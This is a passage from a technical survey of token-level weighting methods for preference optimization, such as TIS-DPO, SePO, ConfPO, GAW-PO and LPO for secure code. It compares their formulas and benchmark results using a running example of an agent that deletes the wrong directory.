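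The true reward $r$ is unknown, so the method estimates it with two contrasting models: $\pi^+$, which favours good tokens, and $\pi^-$, which favours bad ones. The weight is

$$w_t=k\exp\Big(\mu\,\text{clip}\Big[\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t)}{\pi^-(y_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big]\Big)$$

In the derivation, $k$ and $\mu$ depend on the context and on $R^*$, but the experiments fix $k=1$ and use $\mu=1$ for chosen responses and $\mu=-1$ for rejected ones. This gives more weight to good tokens in chosen responses and to bad tokens in rejected ones.

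Clipping replaces any log-ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. Without it, a few extreme weights could dominate an update, a common problem in importance sampling. The limits keep token weights between 0.61 and 4.48 in chosen responses and between 0.22 and 1.65 in rejected ones. Widening the log-ratio limits to −2 and 4 lowered the win rate against DPO only from 79.3 to 78.4 per cent, but widening them to −4 and 8, which allows a single weight to reach 2,981, lowered it to 69.4 per cent.

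*TIS-DPO* compares three ways of building the contrasting models. The win rates below are for LLaMA2-7B on a safety dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 also picked the words that made a response harmless, and the middle column gives their average percentile when all words are ranked by weight. Random weights would give about 50.

| How the two models differ | GPT-4's words, percentile | Win rate against DPO (%) |
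|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be harmless or harmful | 69.1 | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen or on rejected responses | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| DPO with the original or with swapped labels | 88.3 | 79.3 |

The first method needs no training, but it did no better than DPO unless the model itself had written the training responses. In that case it was clearly better, which suggests that the contrast is unreliable on text from other sources. The other two methods each train two extra models, so they use about three times as much compute as DPO once the final run is included. The DPO-based contrast probably works best because it makes the two models differ most.

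### The weights on Ana's path

Suppose both contrasting models have seen many deletion requests. The table applies the *TIS-DPO* formula to invented probabilities for Ana's matched pair.

| Token | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | Clipped log-ratio | Chosen weight | Rejected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_path`, in both | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.41 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| `tmp` | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 4.48 | |
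| `build` | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 1.06 | |
| `home` | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.50 | | 1.65 |
| `ana` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | | 1.00 |

The formula identifies the first path token in both calls, but gives the safe one much more weight because the clipping limits are uneven. This helps Ana because it also makes `etc`, the other dangerous directory, less likely. In DPO, the gradient at this position doesn't change the logits of `etc` and `var`. Here, the surplus weight of 2.83 on the chosen side lowers every token's logit in proportion to its current probability. With the starting probabilities used earlier, the push on `etc` is −0.85. If the rejected token had the larger weight, `etc` would become more likely instead.

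The method handles the tool name less well. In this example, the good model calls `delete_path` less often than the bad one, perhaps because many chosen responses in its training data asked for confirmation first. The net coefficient is 0.67 − 1.50 = −0.83. If the policy gives the tool name a probability of 0.80, the push on its logit is about −0.17. This is small compared with the pushes on the path, but it recurs in every pair that contains the tool, and DPO would not have pushed the tool name at all.

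### Training on a fraction of the tokens

In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a second model to choose which tokens to train on. Their method, SePO, first trains this "oracle" model with DPO on some or all of the preference data. Each token's score is its log-probability under the oracle minus its log-probability under the oracle's own reference model. This is the DPO token reward from *From r to Q* without the constant $\beta$.

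From each chosen response, SePO keeps the $k$ per cent of tokens with the highest scores, and from each rejected response the $k$ per cent with the lowest. With $K_w$ and $K_l$ for the two sets of selected positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\gamma}{|K_w|}\sum_{t\in K_w}\log\pi(y_{w,t})-\frac{\gamma}{|K_l|}\sum_{t\in K_l}\log\pi(y_{l,t})\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. The mask leaves the unselected tokens out, and the loss uses plain log-probabilities, so the policy needs no reference model during training.

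Trained with SePO on 30 per cent of the tokens, LLaMA2-Chat-13B had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.7 per cent with DPO and 16.4 per cent with SimPO. SePO was less consistent in mathematics and coding, where it came first in only 40 per cent of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. Tool calls may have the same problem, because they also depend on several parts fitting together.

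The oracle can be much smaller than the policy. An oracle with 410 million parameters selected tokens for a policy with 6.9 billion and brought it to a win rate of 13 per cent, slightly above DPO's. But the two models must split text into the same tokens, so in these experiments both came from the same model family.

Selecting a fixed fraction of tokens fits Ana's case poorly. Her chosen call has 54 tokens, including the shared beginning, so SePO would select 16. Only three of these spell the path after its first slash. The other 13 would come from the reasoning, the tool name and the punctuation. A smaller fraction would be more precise but more likely to miss the path.

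### Small adjustments around one

*TGDPO* also takes its token rewards from a DPO-trained model, but uses them to adjust weights that start at one. If $\hat r_t$ is a token's reward under that model and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, the weights are

$$a_{w,t}=1+\alpha\hat r_{w,t},\qquad a_{l,t}=1-\alpha\hat r_{l,t}$$

A positive reward strengthens the upward push on a chosen token and weakens the downward push on a rejected one, and a negative reward does the opposite. The paper describes low-reward tokens in the chosen response as losing probability, but as long as their weights are positive, the loss still pushes them up, only less strongly.

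The gradient is DPO's plus $\alpha\hat r_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$ for every token in both responses, all multiplied by the usual factor for the pair. The added terms have the same form as T-REG's regularizer but use DPO's token rewards instead of the prompted ones.

On AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 41.7 per cent under DPO to 43.9, and on Arena-Hard from 30.4 to 34.3. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from locating important tokens. In this experiment, the reward was 0.01 times the token log-ratio and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so a token would have to become about 22,000 times less likely under the DPO model for its weight to change by 5 per cent.

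Using rewards from a DPO model with a different $\beta$ barely changed the results, and neither did quadrupling $\alpha$. The paper presents this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact weights matter little. However, DPO with the same $\beta$ as TGDPO, 0.1, reached only 34.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, so even small adjustments may add up when they favour the same tokens across thousands of pairs. The source of the rewards also mattered in an experiment that began from a model without preference training. TGDPO reached 12.8 per cent with rewards from DPO and 26.9 per cent with rewards from SimPO, although the runs also used different settings.

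All four methods stop shared tokens from cancelling. In the table, $c_t$ is the clipped log-ratio from TIS-DPO, and the last column omits constants that apply to a whole response.

| Method | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Net coefficient of a shared token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cDPO | 1 | $1-s_t$ | $s_t$, always upward |
| TIS-DPO | $e^{c_t}$ | $e^{-c_t}$ | $e^{c_t}-e^{-c_t}$, up or down |
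| SePO | 1 if among the highest scores, otherwise 0 | 1 if among the lowest scores, otherwise 0 | 1, −1 or 0 |
| TGDPO | $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ | $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ | $2\alpha\hat r_t$, up or down |

For a matched pair, the repair is to give every token in the shared beginning the same weight in both responses. A program can find those tokens by comparing the two texts.

### When the second model has not learned the danger

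A contrast can mark `/home/ana` only if at least one of the two models distinguishes it from a safe path. If the training data contain few dangerous deletions, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ may both give `home` a probability of 0.50. The TIS-DPO weight is then exactly one, so the method does no worse than DPO at that token. SePO can do worse than DPO. If the oracle gives the path a low score, 30 per cent of the other tokens may rank above it, and the mask then removes the penalty on the path completely.

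Instructions such as the prompts in *TIS-DPO* don't help the model work out which directory holds Ana's cache either. The harmless prompt instructs the model to refuse anything that could pose a security risk. A model given this prompt might avoid deleting files at all, which would put the contrast on `delete_path`.

Yang and colleagues found that when the oracle was trained on less than 40 per cent of the preference data, the small TinyLLaMA-Chat policy ended up worse than before its own training. The threshold was 50 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter policy and 70 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. Very small oracles gave most tokens similar scores, which were of little use for ranking them. These tests measured general instruction-following, but a rare dangerous command is probably harder to learn from a partial sample than a common preference about helpfulness.

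Even an oracle that has learned to avoid the accident may assign credit to the wrong tokens, because preferences between whole commands can't determine whether the path or an earlier flag was at fault. In one pair of responses in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained with ordinary DPO assigned less credit to the critical phrase "descending order" than a model trained with a variant called DPO-BMC. A method that takes its token weights from the DPO model would carry this error into the next round of training.

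The important tokens may also change as the policy learns. *Se-DPO* (2026), which updates its token weights during training, compared the top fifth of tokens early in a run with the top fifth at the end. The overlap was 33.6 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent expected by chance. Most of the methods in this section compute their weights once, before the final training run. Zhu and colleagues object to using a second model at all, because it adds computation and may generalize badly to new data.

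### Differences of style

Two models trained on opposite sides of a dataset learn every consistent difference between the sides, including tone and length. Suppose Ana's rejected response begins with "Sure", and this word has a probability of 0.05 under $\pi^+$ and 0.30 under $\pi^-$ because the rejected responses in the data are chattier. Clipping raises its log-ratio from −1.79 to −0.5, which gives it a weight of 1.65, the same as `home`. This prevents a harmless word from dominating the update, but it also hides that the two models differed more on the path than on "Sure".

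The weights also depend on position. *TIS-DPO* found that the average weight rises toward the end of long responses, both chosen and rejected, possibly because the DPO-trained models have more context there. Ana's path comes last, so it might get a high weight because of its position alone. Multiplying each weight by 0.995 for every preceding token slightly improved the results, but would leave a path after 200 tokens with only 37 per cent of its weight.

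Matched pairs reduce both problems if the contrasting models also train on them. When the chosen and rejected responses have the same tone and length, the models have less to learn besides the difference in the path.

### Comparisons with other weights

*TIS-DPO* also tested equal and random weights, which carry no information about the tokens. For LLaMA2-7B, Llama-Guard classified 96.7 per cent of answers as safe with the estimated weights, 74.9 per cent with equal weights and 21 per cent with random ones. The random weights are a poor control, though. The paper describes them as random numbers between the clipping limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they were spread evenly, a quarter would be negative and would train the model in the wrong direction. The comparison with equal weights is more useful. It shows that the estimated weights help, but not that they help by marking the dangerous tokens. Shuffling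 the estimated weights among the tokens of each response would test that directly, because it would change only which token gets which weight.

The agreement with GPT-4 comes closer to testing whether the method locates the decisive tokens, but GPT-4's labels are doubtful. The prompt included a sample answer about the use of stolen customer data, which gave "unethical", "use", "any", "better" and "addressed" as the words that make a response harmless. Only "unethical" is clearly about harm. Lin and colleagues collected human error marks, which are more reliable labels, but compared them with the rollouts and not with the weights that enter the loss. For a delete command, people could easily label the decisive tokens, since these are the tokens that differ within a matched pair.

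## Finding decisive tokens from the trained model's own signals

Some methods find the important tokens without a second model. They compute token weights from the probabilities, gradients or attention of the policy itself or a frozen copy of its initial version. The added compute ranges from none to about one and a half training runs. None of these signals measures danger, so each identifies dangerous tokens such as `/home/ana` only if they are also surprising, influential or in conflict with the safe response.

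### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is the probability the policy gives each token, because every preference loss computes it anyway. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, train only on tokens whose probability is at or below the average for their response. If $K$ is the set of selected positions, a response has the score

$$S(y)=\frac{\beta}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad K=\{t:\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\le\bar\pi(y)\}$$

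where $\bar\pi(y)$ is the average token probability. The loss is $-\log\sigma(S(y_w)-S(y_l)-\gamma)$, as in SimPO, with $\gamma$ as a target margin. The mask changes as the policy learns. It keeps about 40 per cent of tokens at the start of training and 45 to 49 per cent at the end.

Yoon and colleagues chose this signal because a few tokens have much larger gradients than the rest, and these tend to be improbable tokens, as the softmax formula implies. Predictable tokens therefore had little influence on the gradient even before the mask removed them.

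On AlpacaEval 2, ConfPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from SimPO's 27.1 to 28.9 per cent for the base version of Mistral-7B, and from 27.0 to 28.3 per cent for the base version of Llama-3-8B. These gains are about the size of the benchmark's standard deviation, 1.6 points. The Llama model's raw win rate rose much more, from 25.7 to 32.7 per cent, but its answers also became about 50 per cent longer. Adding the mask to DPO instead of SimPO raised the length-adjusted win rate more, by 5.2 points for Mistral and 4.0 for Llama.

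PORT also uses token probabilities, but to limit the harm from wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues derive that a token should get less weight when its label is probably wrong and its gradient is large. Neither is cheap to measure, so they compare ranks instead. Let $F(y_t)$ be the share of tokens in the training batch with a lower probability than $y_t$. With the paper's settings, the weight at position $t$ is

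$$w_t=1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,[F(y_{l,t})-F(y_{w,t})]\big)$$

The derivation requires the minus sign, which the caption of the paper's overview figure omits. Across 8,752 tokens, the rank gap had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces. The formula keeps all weights between 1.11 and 2.02, so even the token that looks most like a labelling error gets more weight than it would in DPO with the same $\beta$.

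PORT adds no passes through the model, but the ranks need several pairs per batch. In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the win rate was 39.1 per cent with one pair per batch and 44.3 per cent with 16. For the main comparison, Zhu and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. LLaMA2-7B then reached a win rate of 67.6 per cent with PORT and 56.8 per cent with DPO.

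### Influence on a prediction or a verdict

A token can also matter because it affects what the model computes later. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this with gradient attribution. Their method, TI-DPO, reads a response up to its second-to-last token and takes the highest logit for the next one. The importance of token $i$ is the sensitivity of that logit to the token's embedding $e_i$, the vector that represents the token at the model's input:

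$$I_i=\Big\lVert\frac{\partial \max_j z_j}{\partial e_i}\Big\rVert_1$$

The method rescales these scores to sum to one and mixes them with a positional prior, a bell curve centred on the middle of the response:

$$W_t=0.7\,\hat I_t+0.3\,P_t,\qquad P_t\propto\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{t-\mu}{T/4}\Big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\hat I_t$ is the rescaled score, $T$ is the length of the response, and $\mu$ is its midpoint. The prior is meant to smooth noisy gradients and offset language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text.

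TI-DPO also adds a triplet loss. The policy generates a third response, called the anchor, and the loss penalizes it unless its token log-ratios are closer, by a set margin, to those of the chosen response than to those of the rejected one. The attribution needs another backward pass, which roughly doubles training time.

TI-DPO scored an average of 62.3 across six benchmarks and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, against 57.7 for DPO and 61.1 for TIS-DPO. Other groups have not reproduced this advantage. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval of 35.4 per cent for TI-DPO and 49.0 per cent for DPO. TDPO also did badly in that comparison, so unsuitable settings may partly explain the result. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) tested TI-DPO without its triplet loss and found averages of 40.9 for TI-DPO and 41.0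 for DPO on 11 benchmarks.

In AttentionPO, Huang and colleagues take the weights from a judgement of the pair. The reference model reads both responses without their labels and names the better one with a single token, A or B. Each response token gets the last layer's attention weight from this verdict, averaged over the attention heads. The model judges each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and the method averages the two results. If $A_t$ is the token's share of the attention within its response, its weight in the loss is

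$$a_t=|y|\,A_t$$

The average weight is therefore one. The first token always gets a weight of one, because models tend to put a lot of attention on it regardless of its content. Computing the weights takes two extra forward passes per pair. The weights come from comparing the two responses directly, which could make a differing path stand out, whereas the attention weights of Chan and colleagues come from scoring one response alone.

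The results were mixed. With each model, AttentionPO beat DPO clearly on one benchmark and fell slightly behind on the other.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 |
| | SimPO | 32.3 | 47.0 |
| | AttentionPO | 21.6 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| | SimPO | 56.8 | 54.9 |
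| | AttentionPO | 60.8 | 52.1 |

### Protecting what the chosen response needs

GAW-PO starts from the damage a penalty can do. Lowering the probability of a correct formula in a rejected answer may also make the same formula less likely in the chosen answer. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore compare gradients. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a rejected token, $g_{\text{pair}}$ the direction that makes the chosen response of the same pair more likely, and $g_{\text{all}}$ the average of such directions over the whole dataset. The weight of the rejected token is

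$$w_t=\sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big),\qquad s_t=\max\big(g_t\cdot g_{\text{pair}},\;g_t\cdot g_{\text{all}}\big)$$

A positive $s_t$ means that penalizing the token would work against a chosen response, so the method penalizes that token less. Chosen tokens keep a weight of one. The method gives predictable tokens more weight when computing the chosen direction, because a few surprising tokens would otherwise dominate it.

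The fraction inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. This weighting penalizes every rejected token less than DPO does, and the strongest penalty is less than three times the weakest.

The method computes each token's gradient over an adapter, a much smaller set of parameters attached to the model, because using all 7 billion parameters would take too much compute. It discards the adapter before training. For 209,000 pairs, this took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run. Later runs on the same data can reuse the token weights.

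Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, which is 0.97 points above DPO and 0.65 above TIS-DPO, the next-best method. Nearly three quarters of the gain over DPO came from two benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and LiveCodeBench. GAW-PO also used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's, so some of the gain may not come from the token weights.

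A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied $\beta$. The two methods performed similarly at high values of $\beta$. DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, losing almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average, 47.82, at 0.002, which was higher than DPO's average at any setting. This robustness to low $\beta$ could be useful for a safety edit that needs a large change in one token's probability, but none of the 11 benchmarks measures safety.

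### The five signals on Ana's path

The results in this table are derived from the formulas, not from experiments. In the first two cases, Ana's matched pair has the same 50 tokens before the path, and the policy gives `home` a probability of 0.50 or 0.99. In the third case, the 200 tokens of reasoning before the path differ between the responses.

| Method | `home` at 0.50 | `home` at 0.99 | Path after long reasoning |
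|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | Selected | Left out | Selected if improbable, with about a quarter of the weight |
| PORT | Weight of about 1.42 | Weight of about 1.19 | Weight depends on an unrelated word |
| TI-DPO | Probably a low weight | No direct change | The prior lowers the weight |
| AttentionPO | Depends on the judge | No direct change | Needs 1.4 per cent of the attention to match DPO |
| GAW-PO | Weight above 0.50 | Weight near 0.50 | No effect of position |

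ConfPO has the most obvious problem with a confident mistake, because its mask excludes `home` exactly when the model is most likely to write it. In a matched pair this does little harm. If `tmp` has a probability of 0.005, ConfPO selects it, and raising its probability pushes the logit of `home` down by 0.99, compared with 1 under DPO. But if the chosen response asks Ana for confirmation instead of calling the tool, there is no `tmp` in the same context. The mask then removes the only direct penalty on `home` for as long as the model stays confident.

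PORT also weakens the correction, but only moderately. The weights in the table assume that `home` ranks above 30 per cent of the batch's tokens in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, while `tmp`'s rank falls from 12 to 2 per cent. An advantage of PORT for matched pairs is that it gives both tokens at a position the same weight, so the gradients from the shared beginning still cancel.

For GAW-PO, a rough logit-level calculation with the probabilities from the four-token example (`tmp` 0.15, `home` 0.50, `etc` 0.30 and `var` 0.05) gives an inner product of −0.29 between the gradients for `home` and `tmp`. The gradients clearly conflict, so `home` gets a weight above 0.50. When the probability of `home` is 0.99, the inner product is only about −0.015, and the average direction over the dataset can determine the weight. If many chosen responses list or save files in `/home/ana`, that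 direction may favour `home`, making the penalty weaker still. This could protect harmless uses of the path but weaken the correction Ana needs.

The shared tokens don't cancel in GAW-PO. Each has a net coefficient of $1-w_t$, between 0.27 and 0.73, so training makes the tool name more likely. That fits Ana's request, but training on many such pairs could make the agent delete things too readily.

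TI-DPO might give the path a low weight even in the easiest case. Its attribution measures each token's influence on the last token, which in Ana's call is a closing bracket. The opening brackets and quotation marks help to predict that bracket, but it is the same whether the path contains `home` or `tmp`. The positional prior makes this worse, because it is only about 14 per cent as high at the end of a response as in the middle. The last token would need about 1.6 times the average attribution to match the weight of a middle token with average attribution.

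AttentionPO's token weights depend on where the judge's attention falls. With 200 tokens of reasoning, Ana's rejected response has 214 tokens, three of which spell the path. If 0.5 per cent of the attention falls on the path and most of the rest on a confident explanation, each path token gets a weight of 0.36, about a third of its weight in DPO. If 30 per cent fell on the path, each path token would get a weight of 21. The method also doesn't check whether the judge's verdict matches the label. A model that hasn't learned that the path is dangerous could pick the rejected response for its explanation, and the method would still use the resulting weights.

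### Random and inverted selections

Three of the papers compare their weights with equal and random weights. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for ConfPO, a reliability score for TI-DPO, and the 11-benchmark average at $\beta=0.002$ for GAW-PO.

| Method and model | Method's own weights | Equal weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO, Mistral-7B base | 28.9 | 27.1 | 23.3 |
| ConfPO, Llama-3-8B base | 28.3 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
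| TI-DPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 86.8 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| GAW-PO, OLMo 3 7B | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Random weights did worse than equal weights every time, so concentrating the training signal on arbitrary tokens does not help by itself. ConfPO's random mask kept the same share of tokens as its real mask, so it is a fairly good control. GAW-PO's random weights ranged from 0 to 1, a much wider spread than that of its real weights, so some of their disadvantage may come from the spread rather than from which tokens received high weights.

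Yoon and colleagues also tried the opposite selection, training only on tokens with above-average probability. The model learned to tell chosen from rejected responses by those tokens, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed or fell. High-probability tokens therefore seem to carry little information about general preferences. Ignoring them in an edit is still unsafe, because the model gives high probability to the wrong path when it habitually gets a path wrong.

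The equal-weight version in the GAW-PO comparison gave each rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the method's own weights. This alone raised the score to 45.73 at a setting where DPO had lost almost all its performance. Most of the robustness at low $\beta$ thus comes from a weaker penalty overall, and the choice of tokens adds 2.09 points.

More than half of those 2.09 points come from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and equal weighting scored 62.4. The mathematics scores hardly differed. The HumanEval+ score also fell to 63.0 when Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single average direction with two, and rose to 75.6 with four. These jumps suggest that the score may depend on something narrow, such as the format of the answer.

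AttentionPO's ablations raise doubts about how much precision in token weighting the benchmarks can detect. When Huang and colleagues restored the first token's natural attention, that token received about 8 per cent of a response's total weight, although it was usually just part of an opening phrase. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.19 to 6.93, but the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose slightly to 61.1 per cent. In another variant, the model divided each response into parts and rated their importance from 1 to 5. This coarser method raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.1 to 61.4 and lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 58.0 per cent. Its training used about a sixth as many pairs but five times as many passes over them, so the comparison isn't exact.

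### Evidence about the selected tokens

Benchmark scores can't settle whether the heaviest weights fall on unsafe tokens, and the papers' evidence about the tokens themselves consists mostly of examples.

In the Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning, seven of the ten tokens that AttentionPO weighted most heavily were words of judgement such as "Yes", "True" and "Negative". The Instruct model also gave high weights to "(Note" and to parts of negations such as "doesn". These words often determine whether an answer is right, which may explain some of the gain in quality. A delete call contains no such word, but the explanation before it might (for example, "this doesn't affect your files"), and the judge could give more weight to the explanation than to the call.

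TI-DPO gives an example closer to safety, a question about a headache. In the rejected answer, which suggests taking painkillers casually, "casually" gets a weight of 1.00, "fine" 0.97 and "painkillers" 0.91, while "take" gets 0.03. These weights are sensible, but the paper gives only three such examples. It also correlates the average weight of a response's top five tokens with whether the answer was correct. The correlations were weak, ranging from 0.18 to 0.35 across six benchmarks, and they concern accuracy rather than harm.

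In the GAW-PO example most relevant to Ana, a rejected answer about chemical oxides, the token "acid" had a high weight where it was wrong and a low one where it was right. An edit to `/home/ana` needs the same sensitivity to context. In another answer, with an invented drug combination, the weight was high on the token that began the false name and low on the token that completed it. If paths behave similarly, the penalty would fall mostly on `home`, with little on `ana`. However, both examples involve factual errors, and Dutulescu and colleagues don't report how often high weights fall on the error.

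PORT has the most direct safety measurements. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on the harmlessness part of the HH data with flipped labels, then used a classifier to judge whether its answers were safe.

| Labels flipped | DPO, safe answers | PORT, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 53% |

The improvement is large and grows with the number of wrong labels. We would expect this pattern from a method that resists bad data, whether or not it can locate the harmful words in an answer.

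## Masking all but the difference between safe and unsafe code

Comparing two matched texts shows which tokens differ, so no model is needed to pick out the ones that matter. This suits code because a security fix often changes only a few tokens. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses such a comparison to mask the unchanged tokens in a method called Localized Preference Optimization (LPO). LPO greatly reduced the share of insecure programs in the paper's tests, but the main ablation changed several things along with the mask, so the mask may account for only part of the reduction.

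### Earlier masks for secure code

He and Vechev (2023) introduced difference masks for secure code in *Large Language Models for Code*, with a method called SVEN. SVEN freezes the model's weights and trains a short sequence of vectors, placed before the prompt, to steer the model toward secure code. The training data are 803 pairs of functions from before and after security fixes on GitHub. The loss favours the secure version over the insecure one on the changed tokens, while a KL penalty keeps the probabilities of the unchanged tokens close to the original model's.

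SVEN raised the share of CodeGen-2.7B's programs that were secure from 59.1 to 92.3 per cent. The model's pass@1 (the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt) on the HumanEval coding benchmark fell from 14.0 to 11.7.

He and Vechev compared masks that covered the whole program, the changed lines or only the changed characters. The whole-program mask did worst, but it leaves no unchanged tokens for the KL penalty, so using it removes both the localization and the penalty. Comparing line and character masks is fairer because both keep the penalty. Character masks for secure code combined with line masks for insecure code did best. Many fixes only add something, such as a function call that cleans user input, and a character mask then marks nothing in the insecure version.

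*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used similar masks in SafeCoder, a method that trains the model itself. SafeCoder uses ordinary supervised training on the secure tokens and the unlikelihood loss on the insecure ones. For one of two models, removing the masks reduced security by about seven points more than removing the unlikelihood loss did, while for the other the two removals had almost the same effect.

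### The LPO loss

LPO puts the masks into a preference loss. A standard Python library, `difflib`, compares the two programs token by token. Tokens found only in the secure program get a mask value of one in $m_w$, and tokens found only in the insecure program get a one in $m_l$. All the others get zero. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)-\alpha\sum_t(1-m_{w,t})\log\pi(y_{w,t})$$

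$$\Delta=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_t m_{w,t}\log\pi(y_{w,t})-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_t m_{l,t}\log\pi(y_{l,t})$$

The first term is the masked SimPO loss with target margin $\gamma$. The second is the ordinary supervised loss on the remaining tokens of the secure response. The experiments use $\beta=10$, $\gamma=5.4$ and $\alpha=0.05$.

Take two lines that download a web page:

```
return requests.get(url, verify=True)
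return requests.get(url, verify=False)
```

The second line does not check that the server's certificate is genuine. Suppose each line has ten tokens. The masks select only `True` and `False`. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, $\Delta$ is $\log 0.2-\log 0.7$, or −1.25, and the preference term is 6.65. Its gradient raises the probability of `True` and lowers that of `False` with a coefficient of almost one. The supervised term raises the probabilities of the other nine tokens of the secure line with a coefficient of 0.05. The preference coefficient falls to half its maximum when `True` is about 220 times as likely as `False`.

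This target depends on how much unrelated code surrounds the line, because the loss divides the masked sum by the program's full length. In a program of 100 tokens with the same single difference, `True` would have to become about $3\times10^{23}$ times as likely as `False` to reach the same margin. Each training update is ten times weaker, but the updates continue long after the model has learned the fix.

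When a fix only adds code, the insecure mask is empty, so $\Delta$ contains only log-probabilities of secure tokens and can never rise above zero. It therefore cannot reach the margin of 5.4, and the preference term acts as supervised training on the added tokens. SVEN's line masks avoid this problem, but LPO's token comparison has no such fallback. On average, the masks cover 26.1 per cent of the secure program and 15.6 per cent of the insecure one, which suggests that fixes tend to add more code than they remove.

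In Ana's pair, the masks would select `tmp`, `build`, `home` and `ana`. The supervised term would make the shared tokens more likely, including the tool name `delete_path`. SVEN's KL penalty looks like a better choice for her because it would keep the tool name near its original probability.

### Ten thousand pairs of Python programs

Hasan and colleagues built a dataset called DiSCo to train LPO. They combined 534 descriptions of security issues with 75 Python libraries and prompted GPT-4o for an insecure program, a minimally changed secure version and an explanation of both. This produced 9,987 pairs covering 431 weakness types, and they used 9,489 of the pairs for training.

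GPT-4o's fixes were often incomplete. Security analyzers found problems in 37.4 per cent of the supposedly secure programs. After GPT-4o revised its code once in response to the analyzers, the share fell to 12.7 per cent.

Hasan and colleagues trained Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and three models with 7 billion. The models first learned, through supervised training, to write the security explanation followed by the secure program, and were then trained with LPO. The researchers tested them on four security benchmarks, using CodeQL and Bandit to search the output for known weaknesses without running it. The insecurity score is the percentage of parseable programs with at least one weakness.

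The table shows insecurity on the SecurityEval benchmark, followed by pass@1 on HumanEvalX, a test of ordinary coding.

| Model | Before training | Supervised stage | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0 / 47.0 | 29.3 / 50.5 | 28.8 / 50.6 | 20.9 / 51.3 |
| CodeLlama | 55.6 / 30.4 | 31.1 / 36.5 | 32.9 / 37.0 | 15.6 / 37.2 |
| Mistral | 54.6 / 27.4 | 27.4 / 37.1 | 27.6 / 36.5 | 14.7 / 28.7 |
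| StarCoder2 | 56.3 / 33.2 | 31.6 / 38.2 | 32.0 / 38.3 | 11.4 / 38.9 |

Supervised training on secure programs alone removed almost half of the insecure output. LPO then removed 29 to 64 per cent of the remainder, while SimPO and DPO changed very little.

LPO did best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and security benchmark. The exception was Phi-2 on Asleep at the Keyboard, where the share of insecure programs rose from 64.3 per cent after the supervised stage alone to 73.9 per cent after LPO, and the number of issues per 100 programs rose from 119 to 175. This benchmark has only 29 prompts, so a few of them could account for the difference.

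Mistral's pass@1 on ordinary coding rose from 27.4 to 37.1 in the supervised stage, then fell to 28.7 with LPO. The supervised term in the loss is meant to prevent this drop. All four models used the same weight for that term, 0.05, which may have been too low for Mistral.

To test generalization, Hasan and colleagues removed every weakness type found in SecurityEval or LLMSecEval from the training data. After training on the remaining data, StarCoder2's insecurity on SecurityEval was 16.6 per cent, compared with 11.4 with the full data and 56.3 before training. On LLMSecEval it was 18.5 per cent, compared with 12.6 and 65.8. Most of the improvement therefore carries over to unseen weakness types. They did no supervised-only run on the reduced data, so it is unclear how much of this generalization comes from LPO. SVEN generalized less evenly, raising the share of secure code from 53.4 to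 77.1 per cent on four unseen weakness types but only from 49.1 to 57.3 on 13 others.

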